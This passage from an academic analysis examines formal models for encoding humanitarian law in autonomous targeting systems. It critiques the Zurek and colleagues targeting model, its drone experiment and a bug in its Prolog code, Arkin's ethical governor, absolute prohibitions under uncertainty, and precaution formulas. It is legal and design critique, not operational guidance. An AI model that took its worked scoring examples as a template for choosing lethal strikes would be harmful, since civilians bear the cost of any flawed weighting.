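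The threshold *t* can affect the answer more than its technical purpose suggests. Setting it at 0.1 would remove the fire from the sum, raising the civilian score to 0.63 and lowering the military score to 0.60, although the market would be just as likely to burn. Whoever chooses *t* therefore decides how small a risk to civilians an attacker may ignore, which is a legal question.

Averaging also loses information. A strike that is certain to do moderate harm can get the same expected score as one that will probably do none but may kill hundreds. The designer could separate the two by defining Φ so that the penalty grows faster than the number of deaths, since the system scores each result before averaging. But the tests don't take the spread of possible results into account.

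### Five tests and a ranking

Each decision then faces five tests, and it must pass all of them:

- The *Article 57(3) test* removes a decision if another one brings the same military advantage and a better score for civilians.
- The *proportionality test* removes a decision if its military advantage is greater than its civilian score multiplied by *p*, a coefficient that somebody fixes in advance.
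- The *minimisation test* multiplies each decision's two scores together and keeps only the decision with the highest product, or several if they tie.
- The *goals test* removes a decision that falls short of any of the commander's thresholds.
- The *treaties test* removes a decision with a forbidden feature, such as a type of ammunition that the state has agreed not to use.

With *p* at 1, the strike on the depot fails the proportionality test because 0.64 is greater than 0.58. If *t* had removed the fire, the strike would have passed because 0.60 is less than 0.63.

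Zurek and colleagues count all five as legal tests, but the goals test enforces the commander's wishes. For example, it is meant to stop a lawful attack that would gain too little to be worthwhile. Its thresholds can include one for civilians, so a commander could use it to protect civilians more than the law requires. The five tests do not include distinction because the system has already applied it.

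The system combines the tests as a conjunction, so a decision is lawful only if it passes every test. A very good result on one test cannot make up for failing another, as it could in a system that adds up all the considerations and picks the highest total. Some of the tests involve values, but each test works as a filter.

The system ranks the remaining decisions by expected military advantage and selects the highest. If none remain, no available attack satisfies both the law and the commander's goals. Zurek and colleagues justify the ranking by assuming that commanders would want the most useful of their lawful options. Civilian harm does not affect the ranking, so the system will select the more advantageous of two lawful attacks even if that attack would kill more civilians.

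The description so far covers a decision at a single moment. Zurek and colleagues intend the system to run continuously and reconsider its decision when new intelligence comes in, so that it would detect when an attack it had approved is no longer lawful.

### Which parts may be opaque

Zurek and colleagues divide the system into a *cognitive* part, which finds the options, predicts their results and scores them, and a *reasoning* part, which runs the tests. They allow machine learning in the cognitive part, even if nobody can fully explain its output, but require explicit rules in the reasoning part.

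Kwik and colleagues base this division on two conflicting demands. A modern battlefield is so complex and changes so fast that, in their view, a system practically has to rely on data-driven techniques such as deep neural networks. But the law requires decisions that people can predict and can account for afterwards. A network trained end to end on labelled examples might be very efficient, and Zurek and colleagues note that Google's self-driving cars learned road rules in roughly this way. They doubt that such a network could demonstrably carry out each of the specific tests in IHL. The assessment step at the end of the targeting cycle requires someone to explain why the force attacked, and explicit tests produce a record for that purpose.

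They demand less of the cognitive part because the law doesn't require much more of people. Suppose a commander bombs a hotel where the enemy's high command is meeting. To defend the decision, the commander need only state the military advantage and civilian harm that the staff projected and argue that the balance was reasonable. No commander could say exactly how much weight each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured had carried. Zurek and colleagues conclude that a machine need not be able to either, though they concede that the proper scope of transparency is controversial and needs more work.

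The comparison is fair within limits, but the division leaves most of what people would dispute in the opaque part of the system. For the depot, the record would show that the system rejected the strike because 0.64 is greater than 0.58. An investigator who wanted to know why the civilian score was 0.58 and not 0.65 would have to examine a component whose output may be impossible to explain. A commander can at least say which facts seemed important, and a court can decide whether a reasonable person would have overlooked the others.

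### Values without arguments

In this model, values are part of the legal rule itself, as Mohajeri Parizi explains. Unlike values in Bench-Capon's frameworks, they do not decide which arguments win, because the reasoning part contains no arguments for or against an attack.

Zurek and colleagues give two reasons for leaving arguments out. First, a targeting decision involves evaluation *ex ante*, before the act, and follows a fixed structure. The law specifies in advance which tests an attack must pass, so they think a few logical formulas are enough. In a trial, by contrast, the parties raise points after the event, and nobody knows beforehand what those points will be. The second reason is speed, because most decision systems based on argumentation are computationally complex and the targeting system has to test its options continuously.

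### The drone experiment

The JURIX experiment covered three of the five tests, the ones that involve both civilian harm and military advantage. In the scenario Mohajeri Parizi describes, a country called Alpha is trying to capture a city that Beta defends, and Beta uses the city's smart sensors to follow Alpha's troops. Each district's data pass through a data centre and relay stations, and Alpha sends drones to destroy one of these, which would cut off the data from that district. Each drone carries light and heavy missiles. Only a heavy missile works against equipment inside a building, but it does more damage to whatever is nearby. The drones can recognise civilians and soldiers around a target, and the risk that they will misidentify something or miss is negligible.

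Each of the four districts has three targets, and each target can be attacked with either of two types of missile, which gives six options per district and 24 in all. Each option specifies how many soldiers, civilians and civilian buildings the attack would hit. The team calculated the two scores from these numbers, then randomly adjusted and rounded them. They set the proportionality coefficient *p* at 1.

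The software consists of two agents written in ASC2, a framework for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. One agent controls the drone and contains no legal rules. The other, the *normative advisor*, holds the legal tests. The drone's agent sends the advisor data about its options, the advisor reports which of them are lawful, and the drone's agent attacks the lawful target with the highest expected military advantage. Because the agents are separate, a programmer can change the legal rules without changing the code that controls the drone, and an investigator can see which test an option failed. The team wrote the rules in eFLINT, a language for stating norms, and again in Prolog, a general logic programming language, because the eFLINT version ran slowly even though the model has only a few formulas and no arguments.

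The table gives the outcome in each district.

| District | Lawful options | Attack selected | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 6 | Relay station in a field, light missile | 2 |
| B | 0 of 6 | None | 0 |
| C | 1 of 6 | Relay station in a field, light missile | 2 |
| D | 2 of 6 | Relay station on a roof, light missile | 4 |

In District C, Beta's president is in the data centre with fifty soldiers, and a heavy missile would kill them all along with 150 civilians. This attack scores 0.95 for military advantage and 0.01 for civilians, and the advisor rejects it. The scenario counts the president's death as a military gain without establishing whether the president is a lawful target. The design leaves that kind of question to its distinction filter.

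In district D, two options pass every test. A light missile at the relay station on the roof would kill five soldiers and four civilians, scoring 0.6 for military advantage and 0.75 for civilians. A light missile at a relay station in a field would kill no soldiers and one civilian, scoring 0.5 and 0.9. Both pass the test for minimising harm because 0.6 × 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.9 equal 0.45. The ranking then selects the attack that kills four civilians, because it has the higher military score. Mohajeri Parizi expects such ties to be rare, but a difference small enough to come from rounding could change which attacks are lawful. If the first attack's civilian score had been 0.76, it would have been the only lawful option, because the test for minimising harm would have ruled out the attack that kills one civilian.

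In district B, similarly, the least harmful option is to fire a light missile at a relay station inside a building, which would kill two civilians. This option passes the other two tests but fails the minimisation test because another attack has a higher product, even though that attack would kill six civilians and is itself disproportionate, and therefore unlawful. The drone should probably hold fire anyway, since a light missile is almost useless against equipment in a building, but the goals test would have been the natural way to reach that answer, and the experiment did not include it.

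Mohajeri Parizi calls the results correct "even for controversial cases". They do follow from the formulas, which is easy to check by hand with so few options. But the thesis doesn't report comparing them with what military lawyers would decide about the same attacks, and some are hard to defend as law. In district A, firing a light missile at the data centre would kill four civilians for a military advantage of 0.05. This attack passes the proportionality test because 0.05 is less than its civilian score of 0.5, and only the minimisation test rules it out. The strike on the president, which would kill 150 civilians, fails the proportionality test partly because the target is so valuable. It would have passed if the military advantage had been 0.01.

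The experiment also doesn't test the effect of weighting by probability, because the expected scores are the same as the original scores for all 24 options. Nor did the team vary *p*. The eFLINT code in the thesis multiplies the civilian score by *p* and compares military advantage with the result. The Prolog code does the same multiplication but then compares military advantage with the original civilian score, so changing *p* would have no effect. The experiment didn't reveal this mistake because both versions give the same answers when *p* is 1. The mistake is easy to spot by reading the code, which is a good argument for writing the legal tests as explicit rules.

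The experiment does show that a program can run these three tests on given scores, and that a programmer can keep the tests separate from the code that chooses the attack. Mohajeri Parizi concludes that the main difficulty is evaluating the options, not the legal reasoning, and leaves open whether anyone could build a mechanism that produces the scores. In the experiment, an attack that kills five civilians and destroys no civilian buildings scores 0.7 for civilians, while one that kills two civilians and destroys one building scores 0.6. The first attack therefore counts as better for civilians despite causing three more deaths, and none of the legal tests can correct this.

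## Distinction and absolute prohibitions: rules that may not be outweighed

In the targeting model, a filter removes attacks on unlawful targets before the system scores anything. The filter may look redundant because the model already has a value for civilians, and a designer could instead give any attack on civilians a very bad score.

Suppose a system adds up the reasons for and against each attack and goes ahead if the total is above zero, the score for holding fire. Let M(*d*) be the military advantage of attack *d*, and let the system subtract a penalty *w* if the target of *d* is a civilian. It will then attack a civilian whenever

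> M(*d*) − *w* > 0, which means whenever M(*d*) > *w*.

A large enough gain outweighs any finite value the designer chooses for *w*. Suppose destroying one ammunition depot is worth 1, *w* is 50, and shooting an enemy general's young son would make the general surrender an army worth 60 depots. The total for shooting the boy is 60 − 50 = 10, so the system shoots him. Raising *w* to 1,000 would prevent this, but the system would still kill a child if the death would end the war and ending the war were worth 2,000.

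Capping the scale helps only if the system is certain about its target. If no attack can score more than 1 for military advantage, a penalty of 2 for attacking a civilian outweighs any possible advantage. But a system that works with expected scores multiplies the penalty by the probability that it applies. If there is a 40% chance that the target is a civilian, the expected penalty is 0.8, and an advantage of 0.9 outweighs it.

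The rule of distinction may not be outweighed. Article 51 provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and it makes no exception for attacks that would achieve a valuable enough result.

### Priority, infinity and filters

One repair is strict priority, which philosophers call *lexical priority*. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) uses the term for views on which one consideration always takes precedence over another, however much of the other is at stake. A system built this way would compare options on the first consideration and use the second only to break ties.

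The result depends on what the designer ranks first. Suppose it is civilian protection. Huemer discusses a pilot who plans to bomb a population centre to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The bombs will kill many civilians, but shortening the war will save many more lives. If most of the people saved are civilians, bombing the city scores better on civilian protection, so the system does it. It would also refuse to strike a depot if one passer-by might die. The system therefore allows deliberate attacks on civilians that the law forbids and is stricter than the law about incidental harm, because the legal ban depends on what an attacker aims at and not on how many civilians survive.

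The system must therefore give priority to a description of the act, such as "this attack targets civilians". This only works if holding fire is always an option. Otherwise, because a ranking always puts some option first, the system will pick the least bad of several unlawful attacks.

Another repair is to make *w* infinite, so that no finite gain exceeds it. But then an attack with a 1% chance of having a civilian target and one with a 99% chance both have an expected score of minus infinity, so the system cannot rank them. Scoring an attack with no risk at all means multiplying zero by infinity, which is undefined in standard computer arithmetic.

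A filter avoids both difficulties by leaving the ban out of the sum. It accepts or rejects each option regardless of military advantage, and the system scores only the accepted options. Military advantage cannot outweigh the ban because the system never calculates it for a forbidden attack. If no option passes, the system holds fire.

### Filters in two designs

The most developed value-based model of targeting, by Zurek and colleagues, uses filters rather than values for both of its absolute prohibitions. Neither the distinction filter nor the treaties test takes military advantage or civilian harm as an input.

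The treaties test is crude, though, because it only checks an attack's features against a list. Zurek and colleagues want it to cover provisions that allow a weapon only in certain circumstances, but a list of single features cannot express such a provision unless somebody writes the circumstances into the feature. For example, the feature "incendiary bomb" is too broad if the rule concerns only incendiary bombs dropped near civilians.

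The order of the tests can also cause problems. In district B of the drone experiment, a disproportionate attack made a less harmful one fail the minimisation test. An attack with a banned weapon could rule out a lawful attack in the same way, because the treaties and minimisation tests run in parallel. Running the treaties test first would prevent this.

An earlier design relies much more heavily on constraints. In 2009, Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech described an *ethical governor* for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and it can block a lethal action regardless of how the rest of the system arrived at it.

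The governor's constraints are logical formulas. Some prohibit force and come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when it may fire. Others oblige the robot to use force and come only from the rules of engagement. A strike can proceed only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does, so the default is not to fire. The laws of war sit in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission.

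In one simulation, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. A prohibition covers any recognised target close to a cultural landmark, and the software counts the cemetery as one, so the governor blocks the strike regardless of the soldiers' military importance. In another, an enemy convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, so the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm, rejecting any that would damage the hospital. It finds a way to drop a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill people in the taxi. The convoy's military importance affects this decision because a table sets how much civilian harm is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity.

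The governor therefore separates what the law bans from what must be weighed, as the targeting model later did. The cemetery case also shows a risk in any filter, which applies its formula exactly even where the formula differs from the law. The programmers derived their formula from a rule against attacking cultural property, but it forbids attacking anything *near* cultural property.

### When the system cannot be certain

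A sensor almost never establishes for certain who somebody is. The targeting model assigns probabilities to the results of an attack only after the attack has passed the distinction filter. The filter returns a yes or no, so any doubt about the target has to be resolved inside it. The governor handles this doubt more explicitly. Its perception software gives each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty, which has to reach a threshold.

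Philosophers have examined how absolute moral rules apply under uncertainty. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to cause several people's deaths, perhaps on purpose. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person needs to know how sure they must be that this person is not innocent before shooting the skier. Huemer considers three policies.

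On the *zero tolerance* view, the ban rules out an action if there is any chance that the action would break it. Almost no event has a probability of exactly zero, so a weapon with this policy would never fire. An infinite penalty has the same effect, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. On the *maximal tolerance* view, the ban rules out an action only when the action is certain to break it. It is never certain that a target is a civilian, so the ban would never rule out an attack.

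The remaining policy is a *threshold*, such as allowing a system to attack people only if it is at least 95% certain that they are combatants. Suppose it detects two people, and independent evidence gives each a 0.96 probability of being a combatant. Either attack is permissible by itself. But the probability that both people are combatants is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so the two attacks taken together fail the test. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if it is acceptable to do each of two things whether or not one does the other, it is acceptable to do both. The probability that all the targets are combatants falls further with each attack. After 17 attacks at 0.96, the chance that at least one target was a civilian is about even.

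One response is to apply the threshold to the whole series of attacks. If the first attack had a probability of 0.96, the second would need about 0.99, and a drone that was going to make a hundred attacks would need about 0.9995 for each. Huemer objects that, on this principle, a jury that had already convicted one person would need stronger proof to convict another. An army would also have to decide whether to count attacks by other drones. Either way, how well the rule protects a person would depend on whom the army had attacked before.

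Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue instead that we owe moral constraints to individuals, not to sums of people. Each of the two people has a claim that the attacker be sure enough about him or her, and the attacker has met both claims. The attacker does not also have to reach a probability of 0.95 for the two together, because the pair is not a further person with a claim of its own.

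Huemer gives a counterexample to rules that limit the risk each individual may face. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated. A soldier can end a war either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids shooting the brother but allows the missile, because each inhabitant faces only a 10% risk.

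This is an objection to using a threshold as the only rule. The law of distinction avoids the problem because legality also depends on what the attack is directed at, and all ten cities are full of civilians. In other respects the individual approach fits the treaty well, because Article 50 concerns doubt about whether "a person" is a civilian and does not mention the total risk of a campaign.

Another approach is to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance under risk if agents disregard sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. But small risks add up. If a system ignores a 0.09% chance of attacking a civilian on each of a thousand occasions, the chance that it attacks a civilian at least once is about 59%.

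Some absolutists forbid only *intended* harm to the innocent. A pilot who does not know whom a bomb will hit can still know what he is trying to do. Distinction similarly leaves incidental harm to the proportionality rule, so a small risk to bystanders does not trigger the ban. But as Huemer points out, this leaves open how likely it must be that the people the attacker intends to harm are innocent before the attack is forbidden.

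Huemer prefers to give up absolute rules. If certainly breaking a rule counts against an act with weight W, a probability *p* of breaking it should count with weight *p* × W. This treats single attacks and series of attacks consistently, but a large enough gain can outweigh the finite penalty. A designer has to give up either this consistency or the absolute prohibition, and the law leaves little choice, because it does not allow a commander to attack a civilian however large the gain. A designer who keeps the prohibition has to accept that a long series of attacks, each of them lawful, will probably kill some civilians by mistake.

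### How much doubt the law allows

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but it doesn't give a percentage. Some doubt must be compatible with a lawful attack, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a reasonable commander can attack without being certain. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) traces this standard for judging commanders to an American trial of German generals after the Second World War.

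The presumption also requires the system to assume that a person is a civilian when it has no evidence about them, which a threshold alone does not do. Designers can model the presumption as an argument that evidence may defeat, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. If there is too little, the system can look for more. Arkin's design allows the robot to manoeuvre for a better view, which is in keeping with the duty to verify targets.

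Arkin's thresholds can differ from mission to mission, which could defeat the purpose of the filter. If a commander lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.7 because the target is important, military advantage again outweighs the protection of civilians, even though it appears in no formula. The wording of Article 50 does not support adjusting the amount of doubt allowed to the value of the target.

A threshold also means little unless the score it is applied to is the probability that this person is a combatant. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 96% of fighters and 96% of civilians, and an army uses it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are fighters. It will flag 96 fighters and 396 civilians as fighters, so about four out of five people it flags will be civilians. In a trench full of soldiers, almost everyone it flagged would be a soldier. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous)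 Weapons* argues that a weapon can be reliable only for a particular task, in particular conditions and with a particular user, so no single laboratory test score is enough.

### Surrender, wounds and taking part

Military equipment is the easiest kind of target to classify. Wood observes that combat ships and tanks have distinctive signatures and that combat aircraft fly much faster than airliners, although some anti-tank weapons can mistake farm or construction vehicles for tanks. People are harder to classify because their legal status can change while the system is observing them.

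Recognising surrender is less difficult for a machine than critics often suggest. Wood argues that Article 41 protects a combatant who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to guess at intentions, which critics say a machine cannot read. Soldiers can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, and pilots can waggle their aircraft's wings. According to Wood, machines can reliably recognise signals like these, and some autonomous platforms already do. But someone who waves a white flag and keeps shooting is still a lawful target, so the system has to check both the gesture and what the person does next.

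The legal test for a wounded soldier is whether he can still defend himself, not how badly he is hurt. A soldier who keeps firing after losing a leg is a lawful target, but an unconscious soldier is not, even if he has no wounds. Wood argues that the law expects more of infantry clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, than of a pilot flying over it at high speed. For an autonomous weapon, the standard would depend on its distance and its sensors. This might give states an incentive to fit worse sensors, since their weapons would then have to recognise less. Wood also says that combatants must determine an enemy's condition as far as possible, but this would remove the incentive only if the duty extends to choosing the sensors.

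Direct participation in hostilities is the hardest test. In many civil wars the fighters wear no uniform and civilians carry guns for their own protection, so seeing a gun does not settle a person's status. Wood suggests that an attacker who is in doubt should often hold fire until the person does something hostile, such as aiming at friendly troops, which software can recognise. But a lookout or someone calling in mortar fire on a mobile phone may also be taking a direct part. On camera, the caller looks the same as someone phoning home, because the difference is in what they are saying and to whom.

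Wood cautiously proposes treating all such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part. This follows the presumption in Article 50, but some lookouts will escape as a result. A system that weighed civilian protection against military advantage would have a reason to become less cautious as the lookouts became more troublesome, whereas a filter would keep applying the same presumption.

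### Writing and reading the rules

A filter needs a formula for what it forbids, and Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, doubts that the law of war translates easily into formulas. He is responding to Arkin's argument that armies should build lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) if the weapons would obey the law more consistently than soldiers, who sometimes act out of fear or anger. Schieman agrees that soldiers break the law, but points out that they nearly always understand what it requires. He identifies three difficulties a machine would have in following the law.

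The rules of international humanitarian law are heterogeneous. Some specify exactly what to do in a particular situation, while others are general enough to apply to countless situations. Some forbid or require an act, and others only permit it. A specific rule about ammunition can be encoded as a list of banned types, but there is no similar list for the duty to "take constant care".

The *semantic* difficulty is that legal rules depend on vague words. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, the rule could be very restrictive or restrict hardly anything. Its logical structure is the same either way, so a programmer cannot determine the standard from that structure.

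Schieman's third difficulty is *global reasoning*: one rule often makes sense only in the light of others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interprets this as a ban on assassination, which a reader could not work out from the sentence alone. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display the red cross, but rules of engagement in counter-insurgencies have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded. Fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Judging those rules of engagement requires considering both the convention's protective purpose and how the enemy was using the vehicles.

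These problems affect filters as much as values. A filter prevents military gain from outweighing a ban, but someone has to interpret the ban before writing the filter.

Schieman considers the objection that a weapon need not follow rules if it behaves lawfully, which it could learn to do from examples of lawful attacks. He has some sympathy with this, but thinks such a machine would at best learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, perhaps that targeting them is wrong *other things being equal*. Because the network is opaque, nobody could be confident that it had learned the right rule.

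This is the outweighing problem again, but harder to detect. A network that has learned a penalty of 50 behaves exactly like one with an absolute ban in every test where the gain is below 50. The two differ only in extraordinary cases, which an absolute ban exists to cover and which are least likely to be in the training data. An explicit filter solves this part of the problem because the rule "if the target is a civilian, remove the attack" has no exceptions, but the filter may still depend on a learned component to recognise civilians.

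### Whether distinction applies to the weapon or to the attack

Wood thinks much of this debate wrongly expects weapons themselves to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Distinction governs *attacks*, and the people who decide to attack must comply with it. Rifles and bombs cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but that does not make them unlawful. An autonomous weapon that is bad at recognising civilians can likewise be used lawfully in some places but not in others, and its commander has to know which. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area, whether military or civilian. If someone fires it where there are civilian transmitters and it hits one, the user has been negligent, because the missile behaved predictably.

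Wood tests the argument on an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone with a gun. The drone recognises uniforms reliably but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood rejects the objection that the drone violates distinction because it *targets* civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. He argues that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases, and that the drone is only executing a process, as a guided missile does. Since the drone would kill fewer civilians, he concludes that the law requires the attacker to use it instead of the bomb.

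The argument is persuasive against a general ban based on distinction, and it shows that the law does not require a perfect classifier. But it changes how the law treats a classifier's mistakes. If the civilians whom the drone mistakes for fighters count as incidental harm, their deaths fall under the proportionality rule, which allows military advantage to outweigh harm. Wood accepts that commanders may be able to use even highly limited systems when failure would be a strategic calamity. The absolute ban would not stop a commander from sending a drone that he knows will select some civilians as targets, as long as he does not send it in order to kill civilians.

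That is easier to accept for the command centre, because the building is a military objective and the commander chose it. Suppose the same drone goes into a town to find fighters without uniforms. The town is not a military objective, so the drone may lawfully target only individual fighters, and nobody checks the status of the people it picks out before it fires. Wood's approach would probably rule out many such missions, since he holds that sending a particular system into an environment it cannot handle can breach distinction. But in any mission his approach allows, only the drone's classification of each person directs the attack at a lawful target, so its errors are hard to dismiss as incidental.

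## Precautions: choosing the less harmful attack

After the filters remove unlawful targets, a planner may still have several lawful targets and several ways of attacking each. Article 57 then requires it to choose weapons and methods that minimise incidental harm as far as feasible. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least (Article 57(3)).

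Computers are good at comparing options. According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that existing law lets people use autonomous functions to support and implement parts of the judgements that precautions require. Kwik and colleagues wrote a formula for each rule in 2022, and Zurek and colleagues changed both formulas in 2023.

| Rule | 2022 formula | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(3) | Of two attacks with approximately equal advantage, select the one with less harm | An attack passes if no attack with exactly equal advantage has a better civilian score |
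| Minimisation | Select the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage | An attack passes if no other attack has a higher product of advantage and civilian score |

### Slips in the notation

Some faults in these formulas are easy to repair. The 2022 formula for Article 57(3) ends with "else select Dy", so when two attacks do not have similar advantages, the system selects whichever one the programmer listed second. The treaty imposes no choice in that situation, and deleting the clause fixes the formula. The 2022 minimisation formula selects an attack only if its ratio is strictly lower than every other, so it selects nothing when the two best attacks tie. Replacing "lower than" with "no higher than" fixes this.

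Both 2023 formulas begin with "there exists" but should begin with "for every". They also cover the full list of attacks, but the model predicts results only for attacks that passed the distinction filter, so Zurek and colleagues clearly meant the shorter list. The product also needs a safeguard, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive result. An attack scoring –0.5 for advantage and –0.8 for civilians has a product of 0.40 and would rank above an attack scoring 0.6 on both, which has a product of 0.36. Keeping all scores at zero or above prevents this.

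### When two targets offer "similar" advantage

The 2023 formula's requirement that military advantages be exactly equal is a more serious problem. The scores are real numbers, and two calculated separately are almost never equal. Suppose destroying a rail bridge scores 0.700 for military advantage and would kill forty civilians, while destroying a road bridge scores 0.699 and would kill two. A commander would call these advantages similar, but the formula treats them as different, so both attacks pass. Even advantages that are equal on paper can come out unequal in a computer. In standard binary arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3.

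The exact version of the Article 57(3) test in the 2023 model is also redundant for attacks that bring some advantage. If two such attacks have the same advantage and one has a better civilian score, that one also has the higher product, so the minimisation test already removes the other. The minimisation test would probably pick the road bridge too, so the system would get that case right, but only through a test that represents a different rule.

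The 2022 formula is closer to the treaty because it uses a sign for approximate equality. Kwik and colleagues do not specify how close two advantages must be to count as similar. A system could, for example, treat them as similar if they differ by no more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Target | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rail yard | 10 | 6 |
| Bridge | 9.2 | 5 |
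| Radio mast | 8.4 | 4 |

The yard and the bridge offer similar advantages, and so do the bridge and the mast, but the advantages of the yard and the mast differ by 1.6, which is too much to count as similar. Approximate equality is therefore not *transitive*. The bridge rules out the yard and the mast rules out the bridge, so only the mast remains as an option. If the bridge had not been on the list, the yard would have remained too, so whether the commander may attack one target can depend on another that the system rejects. A longer chain of targets, each slightly less valuable and slightly less dangerous than the one before, could leave only a target of almost no value.

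A programmer might try to stop the slide by making the system prefer the more advantageous of any two targets that are not similar. The system then prefers the bridge to the yard, the mast to the bridge and the yard to the mast, which is a loop. Rounding the scores makes similarity transitive again, but the results are arbitrary near the rounding boundaries. If the system rounds to one decimal place, 0.651 and 0.749 count as equal, while 0.649 and 0.651 do not.

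Comparing each target with a fixed reference point would be better. Article 57(3) concerns a choice between objectives "for obtaining a similar military advantage", and on one natural reading, similarity depends on what the commander is trying to obtain. If the aim is to stop supplies for a week, two bridges offer a similar advantage if destroying either would do that. This reading also accounts for differences in kind, which a total score hides. A hill and a fuel dump might both score 0.7, but a commander who needs to cut off fuel cannot do so by attacking the hill. The model already stores the commander's goals as thresholds on specific values, so it has the necessary data. However, a target that barely reaches the goal would count as similar to one that far exceeds it, which many commanders would dispute.

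Approximate equality can also make the two tests conflict. For example, one attack might have an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4, and another an advantage of 9.5 and a harm of 3.9. The advantages are similar and the second attack does less harm, so the Article 57(3) test removes the first. But the first has the lower ratio of harm to advantage (0.400 against 0.411), so the minimisation test removes the second. No attack is left, although the treaty plainly allows the second.

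### Less harm or a better ratio

The minimisation formulas favour the attack that does the least harm relative to the advantage it gains, which may not be the attack that does the least harm overall. Suppose a commander needs to close a bridge for a week, and an advantage of 5 is enough. Attack X would bring down the whole bridge with a heavy bomb. Attack Y would cut a single span with a lighter one.

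| Attack | Military advantage | Harm | Harm ÷ advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Y | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |

The 2022 formula selects X, which does more harm, even though Y would also achieve the objective. The 2023 formula also selects X. Zurek and colleagues describe the civilian score as inversely proportional to harm. Taken literally, this means that multiplying it by the advantage score gives the ratio of advantage to harm, which is 2.5 for X and 2 for Y. If the civilian score is instead 10 minus the harm, the product is 60 for X and 42 for Y.

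The wording of the law supports Y. In *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) state the customary rule as a duty to take all feasible precautions "to avoid, and in any event to minimise" incidental harm, without mentioning a ratio. The *Tallinn Manual*, an international expert group's account of how the law applies to cyber warfare, adds that an attacker must minimise civilian harm whether or not it would be excessive.

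The case for X depends on the word "feasible". Kwik and colleagues read it as letting commanders consider all relevant circumstances, including the success of the operation. If a precaution would reduce the military advantage too much, they think the commander may choose an option that better balances precaution and advantage. That is a good reason to refuse a precaution that would endanger the mission, but a poor one for refusing Y. Y achieves everything the commander needs, and X's extra advantage is of no use if the bridge only has to stay closed for a week.

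The extra advantage might be useful. If the enemy will repair a single span within a month and the commander will then have to bomb the bridge again, choosing Y could mean two attacks with a total harm of 6. X is then easier to defend, but in that case the commander's real goal was not 5. If the threshold accurately states what the operation needs, the law probably requires Y. The formula cannot capture this distinction because the ratio does not depend on the threshold.

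With the 2023 product, the system can even reject an attack that harms nobody. Suppose the goal is 0.5 and the best possible civilian score is 1. A harmless attack with an advantage of 0.6 has a product of 0.60. An attack with an advantage of 0.9 and a civilian score of 0.7 has a product of 0.63, so the system chooses it. This is very hard to reconcile with a duty to *avoid* harm where feasible.

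A better formula would remove an attack whenever a feasible alternative reaches the goal with less harm. It would select Y, and it would also select the harmless attack. But its results depend on what counts as "feasible". If one attack has an advantage of 100 and a harm of 3.01, and another has an advantage of 5 and a harm of 3.00, the formula requires the second as long as it counts as feasible, although few lawyers would expect a commander to give up so much advantage for so small a reduction in harm. Somebody has to judge how much military advantage to give up for a given reduction in harm, and the goal's threshold does not include that judgement.

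Feasibility also depends on danger to the attacker's own forces, which neither score should include. Using the lighter bomb might require a pilot to fly low over air defences. In one case that the *Tallinn Manual* discusses, most of its experts refused to count preserving the attacker's own forces as military advantage, and considered it only when judging which precautions were feasible. If a designer includes the pilot's safety in the military score, it also affects the proportionality test, where those experts thought it did not belong. The model would need a separate score for danger to its own side, used only in the minimisation test. This score would be easy to add, but the designer would still have to decide how much danger makes a precaution infeasible.

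### Which attacks belong in the comparison

Because the tests run in parallel, the minimisation test also counts attacks that fail the other tests. Suppose the bridge example also included attack V, with an advantage of 10, a harm of 2 and a munition that the state has renounced by treaty. V would have the best ratio, 0.20, so X and Y would both fail the minimisation test. V itself would fail the treaties test, leaving the system with no attacks to return. Zurek and colleagues take an empty result to mean that no attack can meet the commander's goals within the law, but in this case Y could lawfully meet them.

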